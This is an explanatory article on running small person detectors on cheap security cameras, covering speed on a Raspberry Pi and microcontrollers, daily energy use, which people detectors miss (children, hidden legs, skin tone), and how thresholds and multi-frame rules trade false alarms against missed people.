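The $45 Raspberry Pi 5 can run detection without an accelerator if the software is efficient. In July 2026 Ranjan and colleagues published timings for twelve detectors on this board, using ONNX Runtime, a program that runs trained networks efficiently on many kinds of processor. They tested on pictures of fish, but a detector does nearly the same arithmetic whatever the picture shows.

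YOLO26 Nano was the fastest at 133 ms per picture, or 7.5 frames a second. YOLO11 Nano took 149 ms and YOLOv8 Nano 154 ms. YOLO26 Nano was therefore 12% faster than YOLO11 Nano, well short of the "up to 43%" that Ultralytics advertises from tests on an Intel server processor. Larger versions were much slower. YOLO26 Small ran at 2.9 frames a second and YOLO26 Medium at about one.

In the benchmark by Alqahtani and colleagues, YOLOv8 Nano ran in PyTorch and needed 316 ms on the same type of board. Changing the software thus roughly halves the time without new hardware. The accelerator's 31-fold speed-up in Graz was measured against a baseline of about 2,000 ms per frame on the processor alone, which is very slow for a detector of this size. The Graz network also outlines each object, which adds some work, but a plain YOLOv5 Nano took only 139 ms in the tests by Ranjan and colleagues. The language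 model that writes the Graz alerts keeps all four processor cores busy while it runs, and this may have slowed the baseline. An accelerator makes a single camera about twice as fast as well-chosen software on the processor alone.

The processor also needs cooling. Without a fan, the board in Ranjan and colleagues' tests passed 80 °C within minutes and automatically slowed down. With a fan and heatsink, it stayed below 70 °C at full speed. An accelerator leaves the processor free for recording and other tasks, which may be a better reason to buy one than the frame rate. Geerling reports in *Frigate with Hailo for object detection on a Raspberry Pi* that when users run detection on the processor, Frigate, the home recording program, displays a warning that this is only for testing.

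### Seconds per frame on a microcontroller

Microcontrollers are far slower. In *MCUBench*, Sah, Ganji and colleagues (2024) shrank YOLO detectors to fit on seven STMicroelectronics boards and ran them. The fastest detector took 0.1 seconds per 128×128-pixel picture, but its mAP was only 8 out of 100. The most accurate detector on each board scored 35 to 41 and took 1.3 to 12.8 seconds per 224×224-pixel picture. These times exclude the step that removes duplicate detections.

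Those scores can't be compared directly with the COCO scores above because Sah and colleagues tested on Pascal VOC, an easier collection with 20 classes. It is also unclear how strict the scoring is, because Sah and colleagues describe the scores in their caption as averages over ten overlap thresholds, while Le and colleagues list the same numbers as mAP at an overlap of 0.5.

In *µYOLO*, Deutel, Mutschler and Teich (2024) reached about 3.5 frames a second on a microcontroller camera, using 128 by 128 pixel pictures and less than 350 kilobytes of working memory. To go faster, a developer has to give up bounding boxes and use a classifier. Le and colleagues list MCUNet, a network designed for microcontrollers, at 56 ms for a 96 by 96 pixel picture. That figure depends on TinyEngine, software written specially for the network; the same network on the same chip took 1,227 ms with Google's general-purpose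 microcontroller software. MCUNet sorts pictures into a thousand categories, but a yes-or-no person classifier of similar size should run at about the same speed.

### What "real time" means for a security camera

Ranjan and colleagues cite 30 frames a second as the usual minimum for real-time video. A security camera needs far fewer.

Suppose the camera covers six metres of path and a person walks across at 1.4 metres a second. They are in view for 6 / 1.4 = 4.3 seconds. That time multiplied by the frame rate is the number of chances to detect them, and their walking speed divided by the frame rate is the distance they cover between frames.

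| Example | Frames per second | Frames of the person | Distance between frames |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most accurate detector on the slowest microcontroller | 0.08 | 0 or 1 | 17.9 m |
| Graz prototype, processor alone | 0.5 | 2 | 2.8 m |
| Frigate's typical setting | 5 | 21 | 0.28 m |
| YOLO26 Nano on a Raspberry Pi 5 | 7.5 | 32 | 0.19 m |
| Graz prototype with accelerator | 15 | 64 | 0.09 m |

At one picture every 12.8 seconds, the camera photographs only a third of the people who cross. Taking two frames per crossing captures everybody, but gives the detector only two chances to find each person. If it finds a person in 60% of frames, and the frames are independent, it misses 0.4 × 0.4 = 16% of crossings. More frames reduce that risk, but by less than they would if the frames were independent, because someone half hidden by a hedge in one frame is usually still half hidden in the next.

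Tracking sets a firmer minimum frame rate. A person seen from the side is perhaps half a metre wide, so if they move further than that between frames, their boxes don't overlap and simple tracking software can't link the two detections. At a walking speed of 1.4 metres a second, this happens below 2.8 frames a second (1.4 / 0.5). For someone running at four metres a second, the minimum is eight. Five frames a second is a sensible setting for a path where people walk, but a camera that has to follow runners or covers a much narrower strip needs more.

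Frame rate does not measure delay. The Graz prototype processes up to 15 frames a second, but its language model takes 43 seconds to process an alert. By then, the person in the example has been gone for more than half a minute.

For a security camera, "real time" therefore has to mean that the whole system analyses enough frames to detect and follow a person during the shortest visit that matters, and sends the alert before that visit ends. The six-metre path requires about five frames a second and a total delay of less than four seconds. YOLO26 Nano on a bare Raspberry Pi 5 is fast enough. The accurate microcontroller detectors are too slow, but a microcontroller classifier can be fast enough if the owner only needs to know that someone is there.

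### A day's electricity

Five frames a second add up to 5 × 86,400 = 432,000 pictures a day. In the benchmark by Alqahtani and colleagues, a Raspberry Pi 5 with an AI HAT+ used 235 mWh in five minutes of idling, and a day has 288 such periods. YOLOv8 Nano added 0.20 mWh per picture. The daily total is

288 × 235 mWh + 432,000 × 0.20 mWh = 67.7 Wh + 86.4 Wh = 154 Wh

This is an average of 6.4 watts, and at 30 cents per kilowatt-hour it costs about five cents a day. The same calculation for other set-ups gives:

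| Set-up | Idle | Detection | Total per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raspberry Pi 5 with Coral, SSD MobileNet | 75 Wh | 56 Wh | 131 Wh |
| Raspberry Pi 5 with AI HAT+, YOLOv8 Nano | 68 Wh | 86 Wh | 154 Wh |
| Raspberry Pi 5 alone, SSD MobileNet | 62 Wh | 95 Wh | 158 Wh |
| Jetson Orin Nano, YOLOv8 Nano | 104 Wh | 56 Wh | 160 Wh |

YOLOv8 Nano on the bare Raspberry Pi is missing because, at 316 ms per picture, it can't reach five frames a second.

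The benchmark's energy figures for detection are probably too high for a real camera. It reports 0.47 mWh and 21 ms per picture for YOLOv8 Nano on the Coral, which implies a draw of 80 watts above idle, far more than a Raspberry Pi's power supply can deliver. The energy figure must therefore include work outside the timed step, such as receiving each picture over the network. Sixfab measured a Raspberry Pi 5 with a Hailo-8 at an average of 6.5 watts across its single-picture tests and 3.6 to 3.9 watts at idle. At 15 frames a second, that is roughly 0.05 mWh per picture above idle, a quarter of the benchmark's figure, and a daily total of about 110 Wh.

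Either way, the accelerator chip uses very little energy. Hailo lists 2.2 watts at 1,055 frames a second for SSD MobileNet, so the day's 432,000 pictures would take a quarter of a watt-hour. The computer around the chip uses nearly all the rest. Checking for motion first saves much more energy than a more efficient chip would. If something moves for 5% of the day and the detector runs only then, the 86 Wh for detection falls to about 4 Wh, and the total to 72 Wh plus whatever the motion check needs. That is still as much as a large 20,000 mAh power bank holds, so a camera built on a Raspberry Pi needs a mains connection or a large solar panel. Microcontrollers draw milliwatts, according to Le and colleagues, so they are the practical choice for a camera that has to run for weeks on a battery.

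## How accurate are small detectors, and whom do they miss?

Small detectors find most people who are close to the camera and in full view, but they miss many more of those who are far away, half hidden or small. A single accuracy figure doesn't show this difference. *Real-Time, Low-Latency Surveillance* (Chandrashekar and Sajjanar, 2025) reports a typical figure, "over 92% detection accuracy", for a surveillance system designed for the Raspberry Pi 4 and the Jetson Nano, a predecessor of the Orin Nano.

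### What "over 92%" leaves out

Such a percentage means little without five facts:

| Fact needed | Why it matters | What Chandrashekar and Sajjanar report |
|---|---|---|
| Task | Naming what is in a picture is easier than locating it | Detection of five classes: person, vehicle, fire, weapon and intruder |
| Test pictures | Clear photographs are easier than security footage | Their own mix of COCO, Open Images and synthetic scenes, size not given |
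| Share of pictures with people | A camera that never reports anyone is right on every empty picture | Not given |
| Threshold | A higher threshold misses more people | Not given |
| Frames or events | One detection in a hundred frames can be enough to report a visit | Still pictures, no events |

Chandrashekar and Sajjanar also give no separate result for people. They list 92.5% on the Jetson Nano and 90.1% on the Raspberry Pi 4, without explaining the difference. If the test set contained equal numbers of all five classes, a network that got 98% right on four of them and only 70% on people would average 92.4%. The paper names mAP and F1 (explained below) as its measures but publishes neither.

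Changing only the threshold can greatly change how many people a detector misses. Khoshkdahan, Akbari and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Overall Accuracy*, ran YOLOv12-S, a fairly small general-purpose detector, on street pictures with 194,909 labelled pedestrians. It missed 5.9% of them with no threshold, 19.8% at a threshold of 0.25, 31.3% at 0.5 and 62.0% at 0.75. A seller could therefore truthfully advertise this detector as finding 94% or 38% of the pedestrians in these pictures, depending on the threshold.

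Chandrashekar and Sajjanar's system also saves time by not running the network on every frame. It counts the pixels at each brightness level in a frame and calculates the entropy of these counts, a measure of how varied the picture is. It skips frames that have low entropy and have changed little since the previous frame. Without this filter, the system processed 18.2% fewer frames a second. But the counts do not record where the pixels are, so a person walking across an evenly lit wall hardly changes them once in view. Chandrashekar and Sajjanar do not report how often the filter discarded a frame with a person in it.

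### A public test for very small networks

Public datasets give developers the same task and test pictures, so their results can be compared. The standard test for yes-or-no person classifiers on microcontrollers was Visual Wake Words, which sorts about 123,000 COCO photographs by whether they contain a person. Banbury, Njor and colleagues (2024) built a successor, *Wake Vision*, with almost six million pictures.

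Banbury and colleagues started from Open Images, a collection of labelled photographs from the website Flickr. Some labels apply to a whole picture, and many of these come from software that also gives a confidence from 0 to 10. They accepted "person" labels with a confidence of at least 7 to build a large training set of 5.76 million pictures. Other labels come with a human-checked box around the object. They used these to build a "quality" training set of 1.25 million pictures, along with the validation and test sets. Half the pictures in every set contain a person.

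The boxes allowed stricter rules. A picture is left out if a person's box covers less than 5% of it. A painting or statue of a person counts as "no person", while a visible hand or foot counts as a person. Users can change all these rules and generate their own version of the dataset.

Paid workers then relabelled the validation and test pictures, three workers to each picture, for about $7,100. Relabelling the training pictures as well would have cost roughly $600,000. To estimate the remaining errors, Banbury and colleagues checked 500 random pictures from each set themselves. They found wrong labels on 7.8% of pictures in Visual Wake Words, 15.2% in the large training set, 6.8% in the quality set and 2.2% in the validation and test sets. The margin of error is about 2.4 percentage points for Visual Wake Words and 1.3 for the new test set, so the improvement is too large to be due to chance.

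If 7.8% of the labels in a test set are wrong, a flawless network would score only 92.2%. Wrong labels in the training data harm small networks more than large ones. When Banbury and colleagues raised the share of wrong training labels from 6.8% to 15%, their smallest network lost at least 1.3 points of accuracy and their largest 0.5.

The highest accuracy on the new test set is 85.7%, from a version of MobileNetV2 with a quarter of the usual channels. The team trained it first on the large set and then on the quality set. Training on the quality set alone gave 84.9%, and training on the large set alone gave 80.8%, even though the large set has more than four times as many pictures. Random guessing would score 50%.

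This network needs about 1.2 megabytes of working memory, too much for a typical microcontroller. Banbury and colleagues also trained smaller ones on the quality set:

| Network | Working memory | Million operations per picture | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| MobileNetV2, quarter width | 1,245 KB | 36.5 | 84.9% |
| MCUNet, largest version | 393 KB | 56.0 | 85.6% |
| MCUNet, smallest version | 169 KB | 6.0 | 81.7% |
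| MicroNets, smallest version | 72 KB | 3.2 | 71.9% |
| ColabNAS, smallest version | 19 KB | 0.3 | 70.6% |

Reducing a network's memory use to about 170 kilobytes lowers its accuracy by only a few points. Below that, accuracy falls to around 70%. Rounding to 8-bit numbers changed the scores by at most 0.004 under all the conditions discussed below.

### F1 scores by distance, light and depictions

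Banbury and colleagues report results for particular conditions as F1 scores. F1 combines precision and recall in one number:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

In the invented week of front-door visits described earlier, precision was 0.75 and recall 0.90, so F1 is 1.35 / 1.65 = 0.82. F1 stays close to the lower of the two values. A detector with perfect precision that finds only one person in ten has an F1 of 0.18, whereas the plain average would be 0.55. F1 also ignores empty pictures that the detector correctly dismisses, so more of them don't raise the score.

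The table gives averages over three networks trained on each dataset, all tested on Wake Vision pictures.

| Pictures | Trained on Wake Vision | Trained on Visual Wake Words |
|---|---|---|
| Person near (box over 60% of the picture) | 0.91 | 0.89 |
| Person far away (under 10%) | 0.59 | 0.67 |
| Dark | 0.85 | 0.81 |
| Bright | 0.82 | 0.82 |
| No person, but a depiction of one | 0.71 | 0.66 |
| No person, but a depiction of something else | 0.86 | 0.82 |
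| No person and no depiction | 0.87 | 0.85 |

The scores in the last three rows are hard to interpret because these sets contain no real people. F1 can't be calculated without correct detections, so the team must have added pictures of people or scored the rejections some other way. The rows can still be compared with each other. Posters, paintings and statues cause clearly more errors than other pictures without people, which matters for a camera that faces an advertisement or a shop window.

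Detection works slightly better on dark pictures than on bright ones, but "dark" means an average brightness below a third of the maximum, which includes a well-lit face in front of a black background. The result is therefore weak evidence of how well detection works in an unlit garden at night.

### Why distant people score worst

An F1 of 0.59 would mean a recall of 42% if every "person" report were correct, so the network would miss more than half of the people far from the camera. If some reports were wrong, the same F1 would mean a somewhat higher recall.

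"Far away" is also closer than it sounds. Take a camera whose view is 1.2 metres wide and 0.9 metres high for every metre of distance, which corresponds to a lens of about 60 degrees. At a distance of d metres, it covers 1.08 × d² square metres. An adult's box measures about 1.7 by 0.55 metres, or 0.94 square metres, so the person fills this share of the picture:

0.94 / (1.08 × d²) = 0.87 / d²

The share of the picture that a person fills falls to 10% at three metres, 5% at four metres and 0.5% at thirteen metres. With this camera, anyone more than three metres away counts as "far", and Wake Vision's standard training pictures contain hardly anyone more than four metres away.

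In a picture of 96 by 96 pixels, a box around a person that covers 5% of the picture contains about 460 pixels, roughly 12 by 38. A box that covers 0.5% contains 46, roughly 4 by 12, and at that size a person is hard to tell from a fence post. Banbury and colleagues found that enlarging the input picture improved detection of distant people much more than adding channels did, for the same amount of computation. The two changes were about equally useful on the test set as a whole, so a developer who looks only at overall accuracy could easily choose the one that helps less with distant people.

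Accuracy also depends on the training pictures. Visual Wake Words includes people who fill as little as 0.5% of the picture, while Wake Vision's limit is 5%. This is probably why networks trained on Visual Wake Words do better with distant people (0.67 against 0.59), although they do worse in most other conditions. Lowering Wake Vision's limit to 0.5% disproportionately reduced performance in other settings. The standard limit suits a doorbell, whose visitors stand a metre or two away. A camera covering a six-metre path needs smaller figures in its training data, a larger input picture and probably a larger network.

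### From photographs to security footage

The people who took these test pictures were pointing a camera at a subject, so the subject is usually large, near the centre and at eye level. A security camera often looks down from a wall or ceiling, and a person directly below it appears mostly as head and shoulders. A fisheye lens, which covers a whole room, makes people near the edge of the picture look bent and tilted. At night, many cameras switch to infrared light and produce grey pictures in which a dark coat can look white. Rain adds streaks and blurs outlines. Ordinary photographs give a network few examples of these conditions to train on.

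A small network can lose several percentage points when its training and test pictures come from different collections, even if both consist of web photographs. Banbury and colleagues tested a ColabNAS network with 22 kilobytes of working memory on Visual Wake Words. It scored 75.5% after training on that dataset and 69.9% after training on Wake Vision. The much larger MobileNetV2 improved slightly with the same change. The smallest networks thus seem to depend most on training pictures that match the places where they will be used.

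The team also tested its networks on three collections of quite different pictures, one filmed from a vehicle and two from surveillance cameras, partly from overhead and with fisheye distortion. Training on Wake Vision generally gave better results than training on Visual Wake Words, though the margin varied. But these tests don't show how much accuracy is lost to the change in viewpoint alone, because the share of pictures with people changes too. In the larger surveillance collection, 5,265 of 6,603 pictures contain a person, so a program that always answered "person" would be right 80% of the time, compared with 50% on the Wake Vision test.

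Li, Sarro and colleagues (2023), in *Dark-Skin Individuals Are at More Risk on the Street*, ran eight detectors on four sets of pictures taken from cars. On average, the detectors missed 21.7% of adults by day and 41.9% at night. The increase varied greatly between detectors. Faster R-CNN, a general-purpose detector, missed 6.0% by day and 10.0% at night, while ALFNet, a specialised pedestrian detector, missed 26.6% and 65.1%. Khoshkdahan and colleagues report that the standard version of ALFNet was trained on CityPersons, which contains only daytime pictures. This probably explains much of the difference, although the day and night pictures also came partly from different cities. An owner who needs a camera mainly at night therefore has reason to ask what pictures its detector was trained on.

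Banbury and colleagues found that networks with grey input lost more accuracy on bright pictures than networks with colour input, which may be relevant to infrared cameras. A network for a camera that switches to grey at night needs training and testing in that mode.

Detectors are hard to test in bad weather because datasets contain so few pictures of it. Li and colleagues found only 277 rainy pictures, compared with 3,800 dry ones, and too few with fog or snow to analyse. Their annotators couldn't tell the weather in another 1,840. A few hundred frames recorded at the camera's actual position, including some at night and in rain, are a better guide to accuracy there than any published score.

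### Posture and hidden legs

Researchers look for differences between groups of people by labelling everyone in a set of pictures and comparing miss rates. This works only for people whom annotators can see well enough to label, so the comparisons mostly leave out the people who are hardest to detect. Li and colleagues labelled people who were at least 50 pixels tall with little or nothing hidden. In the Wake Vision results, the F1 score is 0.93 for women and 0.91 for men, but 0.77 for the 4,940 test pictures in which annotators could not judge the person's gender.

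Posture is easier to assess from a distance. Khoshkdahan and colleagues used street pictures from 31 European cities, with 17 points marked on each pedestrian's body, such as knees, elbows and eyes. A program used these points to sort people by posture. It classed legs as together if both knees were straight and the legs were nearly parallel, which usually means the person is standing still. The team then compared miss rates for eight detectors at a threshold of 0.25.

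| Comparison | Average difference in miss rate |
|---|---|
| Legs together, compared with legs apart or bent | 6.8 points higher |
| Arms straight, compared with an elbow bent | 4.9 points higher |
| Seen from the side, compared with from behind | 6.3 points higher |
| Seen from the side, compared with from the front | 3.0 points higher |
| Ankle, knee or hip hidden | 21.1 points higher |
| Wrist, elbow or shoulder hidden | 12.2 points higher |
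| Eye, ear or nose hidden | 4.7 points higher |

The average miss rate was 22.5%, so hidden legs come close to doubling it. With almost 195,000 people, even a trivial difference is statistically significant. Khoshkdahan and colleagues therefore also calculated Cohen's h, which measures the difference between two proportions p and q independently of the sample size:

h = 2 × (arcsin √p − arcsin √q)

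By a common rule of thumb, an effect size of 0.2 is small and 0.5 is medium. Leg position has an average effect of 0.16, and a hidden ankle has an effect of about 0.55. The hidden-ankle effect may partly reflect other causes, since people behind parked cars are often in crowds or have other parts of their bodies hidden too. The posture differences remained among people more than 110 pixels tall, so small size in the image does not explain them.

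These results are bad for front-door cameras because a visitor waiting at the door stands still, often with legs together, and a low wall or hedge may hide everything below the waist. A larger version of the same network doesn't necessarily help. The difference for leg position was 11.4 points for YOLOv12-S and 12.1 for the much larger YOLOv12-X. Training YOLOv12-S further on pictures of pedestrians cut the penalty for a hidden left ankle from 32.7 to 20.9 points but raised the overall miss rate from 19.8% to 22.9% at the same threshold. The most accurate of the eight detectors, Cascade R-CNN, missed only 5.6% of people and also had the smallest differences between groups.

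Detectors have been tested less on more unusual postures. In Ono's trial with one person on a swing, the smallest YOLOv5 did worse than in general scenes, but the next larger version scored about 0.93 in both. The larger model's extra capacity helped here, but one person on one swing is weak evidence.

Several of these disadvantages apply to wheelchair users. They sit, the chair hides part of their legs, and most people in training pictures are upright. *Disability Representations* (2024) cites earlier work in which leading detection models detected disabled people less often than others, but it gives no figures. None of the tests by Banbury, Li or Khoshkdahan and their colleagues treats wheelchair users as a separate group. The disadvantage is therefore plausible, but its size is unknown. Anyone who installs a camera to open a door or call for help should test it with wheelchair users first.

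People can also evade detectors on purpose, which none of these miss rates take into account.

### Children, older people and women

The best-supported difference between groups is that detectors miss a larger share of children than of adults. In *Age and gender bias in pedestrian detection algorithms* (2019), Brandão found higher miss rates for children in all 24 pedestrian detectors tested. Many of those methods are now out of date, but Li and colleagues found the same with newer ones. Across 591 children and 19,524 adults, the eight detectors they tested missed an average of 46.6% of the children and 26.9% of the adults, a gap of 19.7 percentage points. The difference was statistically significant in 30 of 32 combinations of detector and dataset. A revised version, published in 2025 as *Bias Behind the Wheel*, reports a similar gap of 20.1 points.

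Li and colleagues attribute this to size. Children have smaller boxes in the pictures, and so do the people whom the detectors miss. They did not compare children with adults of the same height in pixels, so other causes remain possible. Wake Vision's results fit their explanation, however, because its pictures contain few small figures and young people score as well as anyone else in them:

| Perceived group | Test pictures | F1 |
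|---|---|---|
| Young | 884 | 0.94 |
| Middle-aged | 6,595 | 0.91 |
| Older | 276 | 0.94 |
| Age unclear | 3,837 | 0.71 |
| Women | 2,157 | 0.93 |
| Men | 3,918 | 0.91 |
| Gender unclear | 4,940 | 0.77 |

Children are therefore probably harder to detect than adults at the far end of the drive, but not at the door.

The evidence on older people is contradictory. In Wake Vision, detectors do as well on older people as on the young, but the dataset has only 276 pictures of older people, so a recall of about 90% has a margin of error of 3.5 points either way. *Fair human-centric image dataset for ethical AI benchmarking* (Xiang, Andrews and colleagues, 2025) reports lower performance for older people. The study tested many kinds of image model on 10,318 pictures of 1,981 people from 81 countries and areas, all of whom had agreed to take part and most of whom stated their own age. Person detection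 was only one of the tasks, which ranged from recognising faces to answering questions about pictures. The finding is therefore a reason to test detectors on older people, but it doesn't establish that cameras miss them more often.

Detection accuracy differs little between women and men. Brandão found no statistically significant difference. Li and colleagues, in the first version of their study, also found no significant difference, with average miss rates of 24.3% for women and 23.2% for men. At night, however, the rates were 40.1% and 36.6%, and the difference was significant for six of the eight detectors. Wake Vision's scores are slightly better for women but are not broken down by day and night. The evidence for a night-time difference therefore comes from a single study, and the cause is unclear.

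### Skin tone and low light

Studies disagree most about skin tone. Wilson, Hoffman and Morgenstern first drew wide attention to the issue in *Predictive Inequity in Object Detection* (2019). They had annotators sort pedestrians in BDD100K, a collection of American street scenes, into lighter and darker skin types. The detectors they trained consistently did better on the lighter group, by 4 to 10 points of average precision, the measure that mAP averages. Neither time of day nor partly hidden bodies explained the difference, though the training data contained about 3.5 times as many lighter-skinned people.

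The test set was very small, with 387 lighter-skinned and 100 darker-skinned people. Wilson and colleagues estimated the uncertainty themselves. For a group of n people, the measured score should lie within

√(ln(1/δ) / n)

of the true one, except with probability δ. With n = 100 and δ = 0.05, this comes to 0.17, much more than the difference they were trying to measure. To confirm a true difference of 0.05, they calculated, they would have needed about 12,000 lighter-skinned and 4,000 darker-skinned people. They argued that the pattern was still unlikely to be accidental, because it also appeared in the larger training set and with many different training settings.

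Li and colleagues seemed to confirm the finding in 2023. The eight detectors they tested missed 38.6% of dark-skinned pedestrians and 31.1% of light-skinned ones, a difference of 7.5 points. But two detectors, YOLOX and RetinaNet, accounted for nearly all of that difference, with gaps of 30.7 and 28.0 points, while the other six averaged 0.2 points. YOLOX and RetinaNet also had the same miss rate for dark-skinned people, 38.78%, while the other two general-purpose detectors missed about 4% of them. This looks more like a processing fault than a property of the two networks. In the study's 2025 revision, the average difference is 0.44 points.

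The claim about low light has the same weakness. In the 2023 version, the average difference grew from 7.1 points by day to 9.7 at night. Excluding YOLOX and RetinaNet, the detectors' miss rate was 0.6 points higher for dark-skinned people by day but 2.0 points higher for light-skinned people at night. Judging from the percentages, the night pictures contained only about 116 dark-skinned people, too few to establish a difference of this size in either direction. The study also isn't independent of the earlier one, because its 3,513 skin-tone labels come from Wilson and colleagues, who collected them for their training pictures.

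A larger test with different pictures found a small difference. For *FACET*, Gustafson, Rolland and colleagues (2023) hired trained annotators to describe 50,000 people in 32,000 photographs, using a scale of ten skin tones. They then measured Faster R-CNN's recall at two levels of required overlap (IoU) between its box and the correct one.

| Skin tone | Recall at an IoU of 0.5 | Recall at an IoU of 0.75 |
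|---|---|---|
| Lightest | 98.4% | 85.0% |
| Fifth of ten | 98.2% | 82.6% |
| Ninth | 97.3% | 81.1% |
| Darkest | 96.5% | 80.4% |

The difference between the darkest and lightest skin tones is 1.9 percentage points at the looser overlap and 4.6 at the stricter one. Much of it therefore comes from how precisely the detector places the box, which hardly matters for an alert at the door. But even at the looser overlap, the detector missed 3.5% of people with the darkest skin, more than twice the 1.6% it missed among those with the lightest. The figures for the darkest tone come from about a thousand people.

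The difference between skin tones also varied with hairstyle. Among bald people, recall at the looser overlap was 99.0% for the three lightest skin tones and 96.7% for the three darkest. Among people with straight hair, recall was slightly higher for the darker group. Gustafson and colleagues counted every box the detector produced, however low its score. A camera with a threshold of 0.5 discards many of these boxes, so if darker-skinned people tend to get lower scores, the difference would be larger in practice than in this test.

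Current evidence suggests that detection differs by up to about two points between skin tones, far less than the gap of about twenty points for children and for people whose legs are hidden. Almost all of this evidence comes from detectors larger than those on a cheap camera, and from pictures in which the person is large enough for annotators to judge their skin tone. The dataset by Xiang and colleagues could support a better test because it records skin tone and lighting for people who consented to this use.

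## Why do accurate detectors still raise false alarms?

A camera at a front door analyses hundreds of thousands of pictures a day, and very few of them contain a person. Even a small error rate on the rest can therefore produce as many false alarms as there are real visits. The base rate here is the share of pictures that contain a person, and overlooking it is called the base-rate fallacy.

### The arithmetic of rare events

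At five frames a second, a detector processes 432,000 frames a day. If it wrongly reports a person in 0.01% of them, it produces about 43 false detections a day. These might all come from one spider on the lens, in which case tracking software would group them into a single event, or they might happen at 43 separate times and trigger 43 alerts. Estimating the number of false alerts therefore requires counting events rather than frames.

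Take an invented day with 10 real visits and 200 other movements, such as cats, branches and headlights. The detector reports 95% of the visits and 5% of the other movements:

real alerts = 10 × 0.95 = 9.5

false alerts = 200 × 0.05 = 10

precision = 9.5 / (9.5 + 10) = 49%

About half the alerts are false, even though the detector is right 95% of the time both when a person is present and when no one is. On a day with only one visit, 9% of the same detector's alerts would be correct.

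An accurate detector can still raise mostly false alarms when few of the pictures it processes contain a person. Test sets don't show this if half their pictures contain a person, as in Wake Vision, where the best small network gets about 86% right. If that network is equally accurate on pictures with and without people, 86% of its "person" reports on the test set are correct. But if only 2% of 10,000 pictures, or 200, contain a person, it reports 172 of those and also 14% of the 9,800 empty ones, which is 1,372. Its precision, the share of its reports that are correct, falls to 172 / 1,544, or 11%.

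Software that looks for attacks on computer networks has the same problem. *The Exclusion Ratchet* (2026) cites a count from a monitoring centre that received 24,000 to 134,000 alerts a day, of which 0.01% were true attacks. Another 49% correctly detected activity that had a legitimate explanation, like a camera alert about the owner coming home.

Benchmark scores can also hide how often a system would raise an alarm. *Benchmark AUC Is Not Deployable Reliability* (2026) examined software that flags unusual events in surveillance video. When set to catch 90% of the unusual frames at ten frames a second, the software produced a median of 31,931 false alarms an hour. An hour at that speed has 36,000 frames, so the software flagged nearly nine in ten, about as many as it would have by picking 90% of frames at random. Most of these tests used footage from a different collection than the training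 data. With footage from the same collection, the median was still 26,406.

### What a higher threshold costs

The simplest way to reduce false alarms is to raise the confidence threshold. *Moving Like a Human* (2026) reports results for a small person detector made for drones, tested on 4,200 frames without people. The last column shows results with a second program that checks each detection.

| Threshold | False detections per frame | With second check |
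|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.338 | 0.165 |
| 0.5 | 0.012 | 0.004 |
| 0.7 | 0.000 | 0.000 |

Raising the threshold from 0.3 to 0.5 removed 96% of the false detections. The remaining 0.012 per frame would still produce about 5,200 a day at five frames a second. The zeros don't show that false detections would be rare over a full day, because 4,200 frames cover only 14 minutes at that speed, and a figure that rounds to 0.000 per frame could still mean 200 false detections a day.

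Raising the threshold also makes a detector miss more people, and the number missed rose steeply in the street pictures that Khoshkdahan and colleagues used. As long as some coats score higher than some people, no threshold can eliminate both false alarms and missed people. *Calibrated Alarm Thresholds for Compact Fire and Smoke Detectors* (2026) reports the same problem for small fire detectors. Some pictures of real fires score so low that a threshold set to catch nearly all fires also causes many false alarms, mostly from fog, clouds and lamps.

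A threshold that works in one place may also fail in another, so a factory setting may need adjusting at each site. In *Aerial Person Detection under Edge Constraints* (2026), a threshold chosen to give one false detection per frame produced up to 3.08 per frame at new locations.

The right setting depends on what each error costs. Let p be the chance that an alert is about a real person, M the cost of a missed person and F the cost of a false alarm. Sending the alert is worthwhile if

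p × M > (1 − p) × F, or p > F / (F + M)

If a missed visit bothers a homeowner four times as much as a needless message, an alert is worth sending when the probability that someone is there is above 1 / (1 + 4), or 20%. A confidence score of 0.2 does not mean that one in five such detections is real, so the owner has to work out the actual share from the camera's own alerts.

A guard company pays someone to look at every clip. If it has 100 cameras and each sends ten false alerts a day, reviewing those 1,000 clips at 30 seconds each takes more than eight hours. To avoid that work, the company will accept more missed detections than a homeowner would, unless its contract makes a missed intruder very expensive. For the police, a false alarm can mean a wasted trip.

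The UK Home Office built this trade-off into i-LIDS, its test for video analysis software. *The i-LIDS User Guide* (2011) scores systems with a weighted version of F1, in which r is recall, p is now precision and α is the "recall bias":

F1 = (α + 1) × r × p / (r + α × p)

A higher α gives recall more weight. For detecting intruders between two fences, α is 0.65 if a guard has to respond immediately and 75 if the software only decides what to record. In the invented week of front-door visits, the higher threshold improves the live-alert score from 0.80 to 0.84 but cuts the recording score from 0.90 to 0.76. The same camera may therefore need a low threshold for saving clips and a higher one for sending alerts.

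### Requiring several frames in a row

Many programs raise an alarm only after the detector has found a person in several successive frames. If the detector wrongly reports someone in 1% of empty frames, and these errors are independent, the chance of five in a row is 0.01⁵, or one in ten billion. At five frames per second, that would mean about one false alarm in 63 years.

But the errors are not independent. A coat on a hook looks much the same in every frame, so if the detector mistakes it for a person once, it will probably do so five times. *Query-Composition Sensitivity of Open-Vocabulary Detectors in Under-Canopy Search and Rescue* (2026) tested detectors on 4,400 pictures without a person. For three of the detectors, between 63% and 79% of the false "person" detections overlapped with people's belongings. The share is probably lower at a front door, because these pictures come from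 a test about finding lost people and their things.

The rule also misses some people. Someone crossing the six-metre path described earlier appears in about 21 frames. If the detector finds them in 60% of frames, independently each time, five detections in a row occur in only about half of all crossings. Requiring detections in any three of five consecutive frames instead catches at least 98% of crossings and, with the 1% error rate above, raises at most about four false alarms a day.

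*A Multi-Task Deep Learning Framework for Real-Time Intelligent Video Surveillance* (2026) combines several such rules, including votes weighted by confidence, and credits them with most of its reduction in false alarms. They work well against brief errors, such as those caused by a moth or a flash of headlights. For the coat, a better rule is to require the detected object to have moved across the picture at some point. *Perimeter Intrusion Detection by Video Surveillance* (Lohani, Crispim-Junior and colleagues, 2022) describes a system that waits until an intruder has moved towards the target for at least two seconds. At a front door, the rule should still count a visitor who has walked up and is now standing still.

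### Zones, size limits and infrared sensors

A detection zone is a part of the picture that the owner marks, and the software ignores boxes outside it. Lohani and colleagues call this the most common filter in intrusion detection. It works very well against a busy pavement or a neighbour's washing line outside the zone, but not against a coat inside it. The result also depends on which point of the box the software checks. On level ground, the bottom edge is usually better than the centre because it shows where the person is standing. The centre may appear to be over the lawn while the person's feet are on the pavement.

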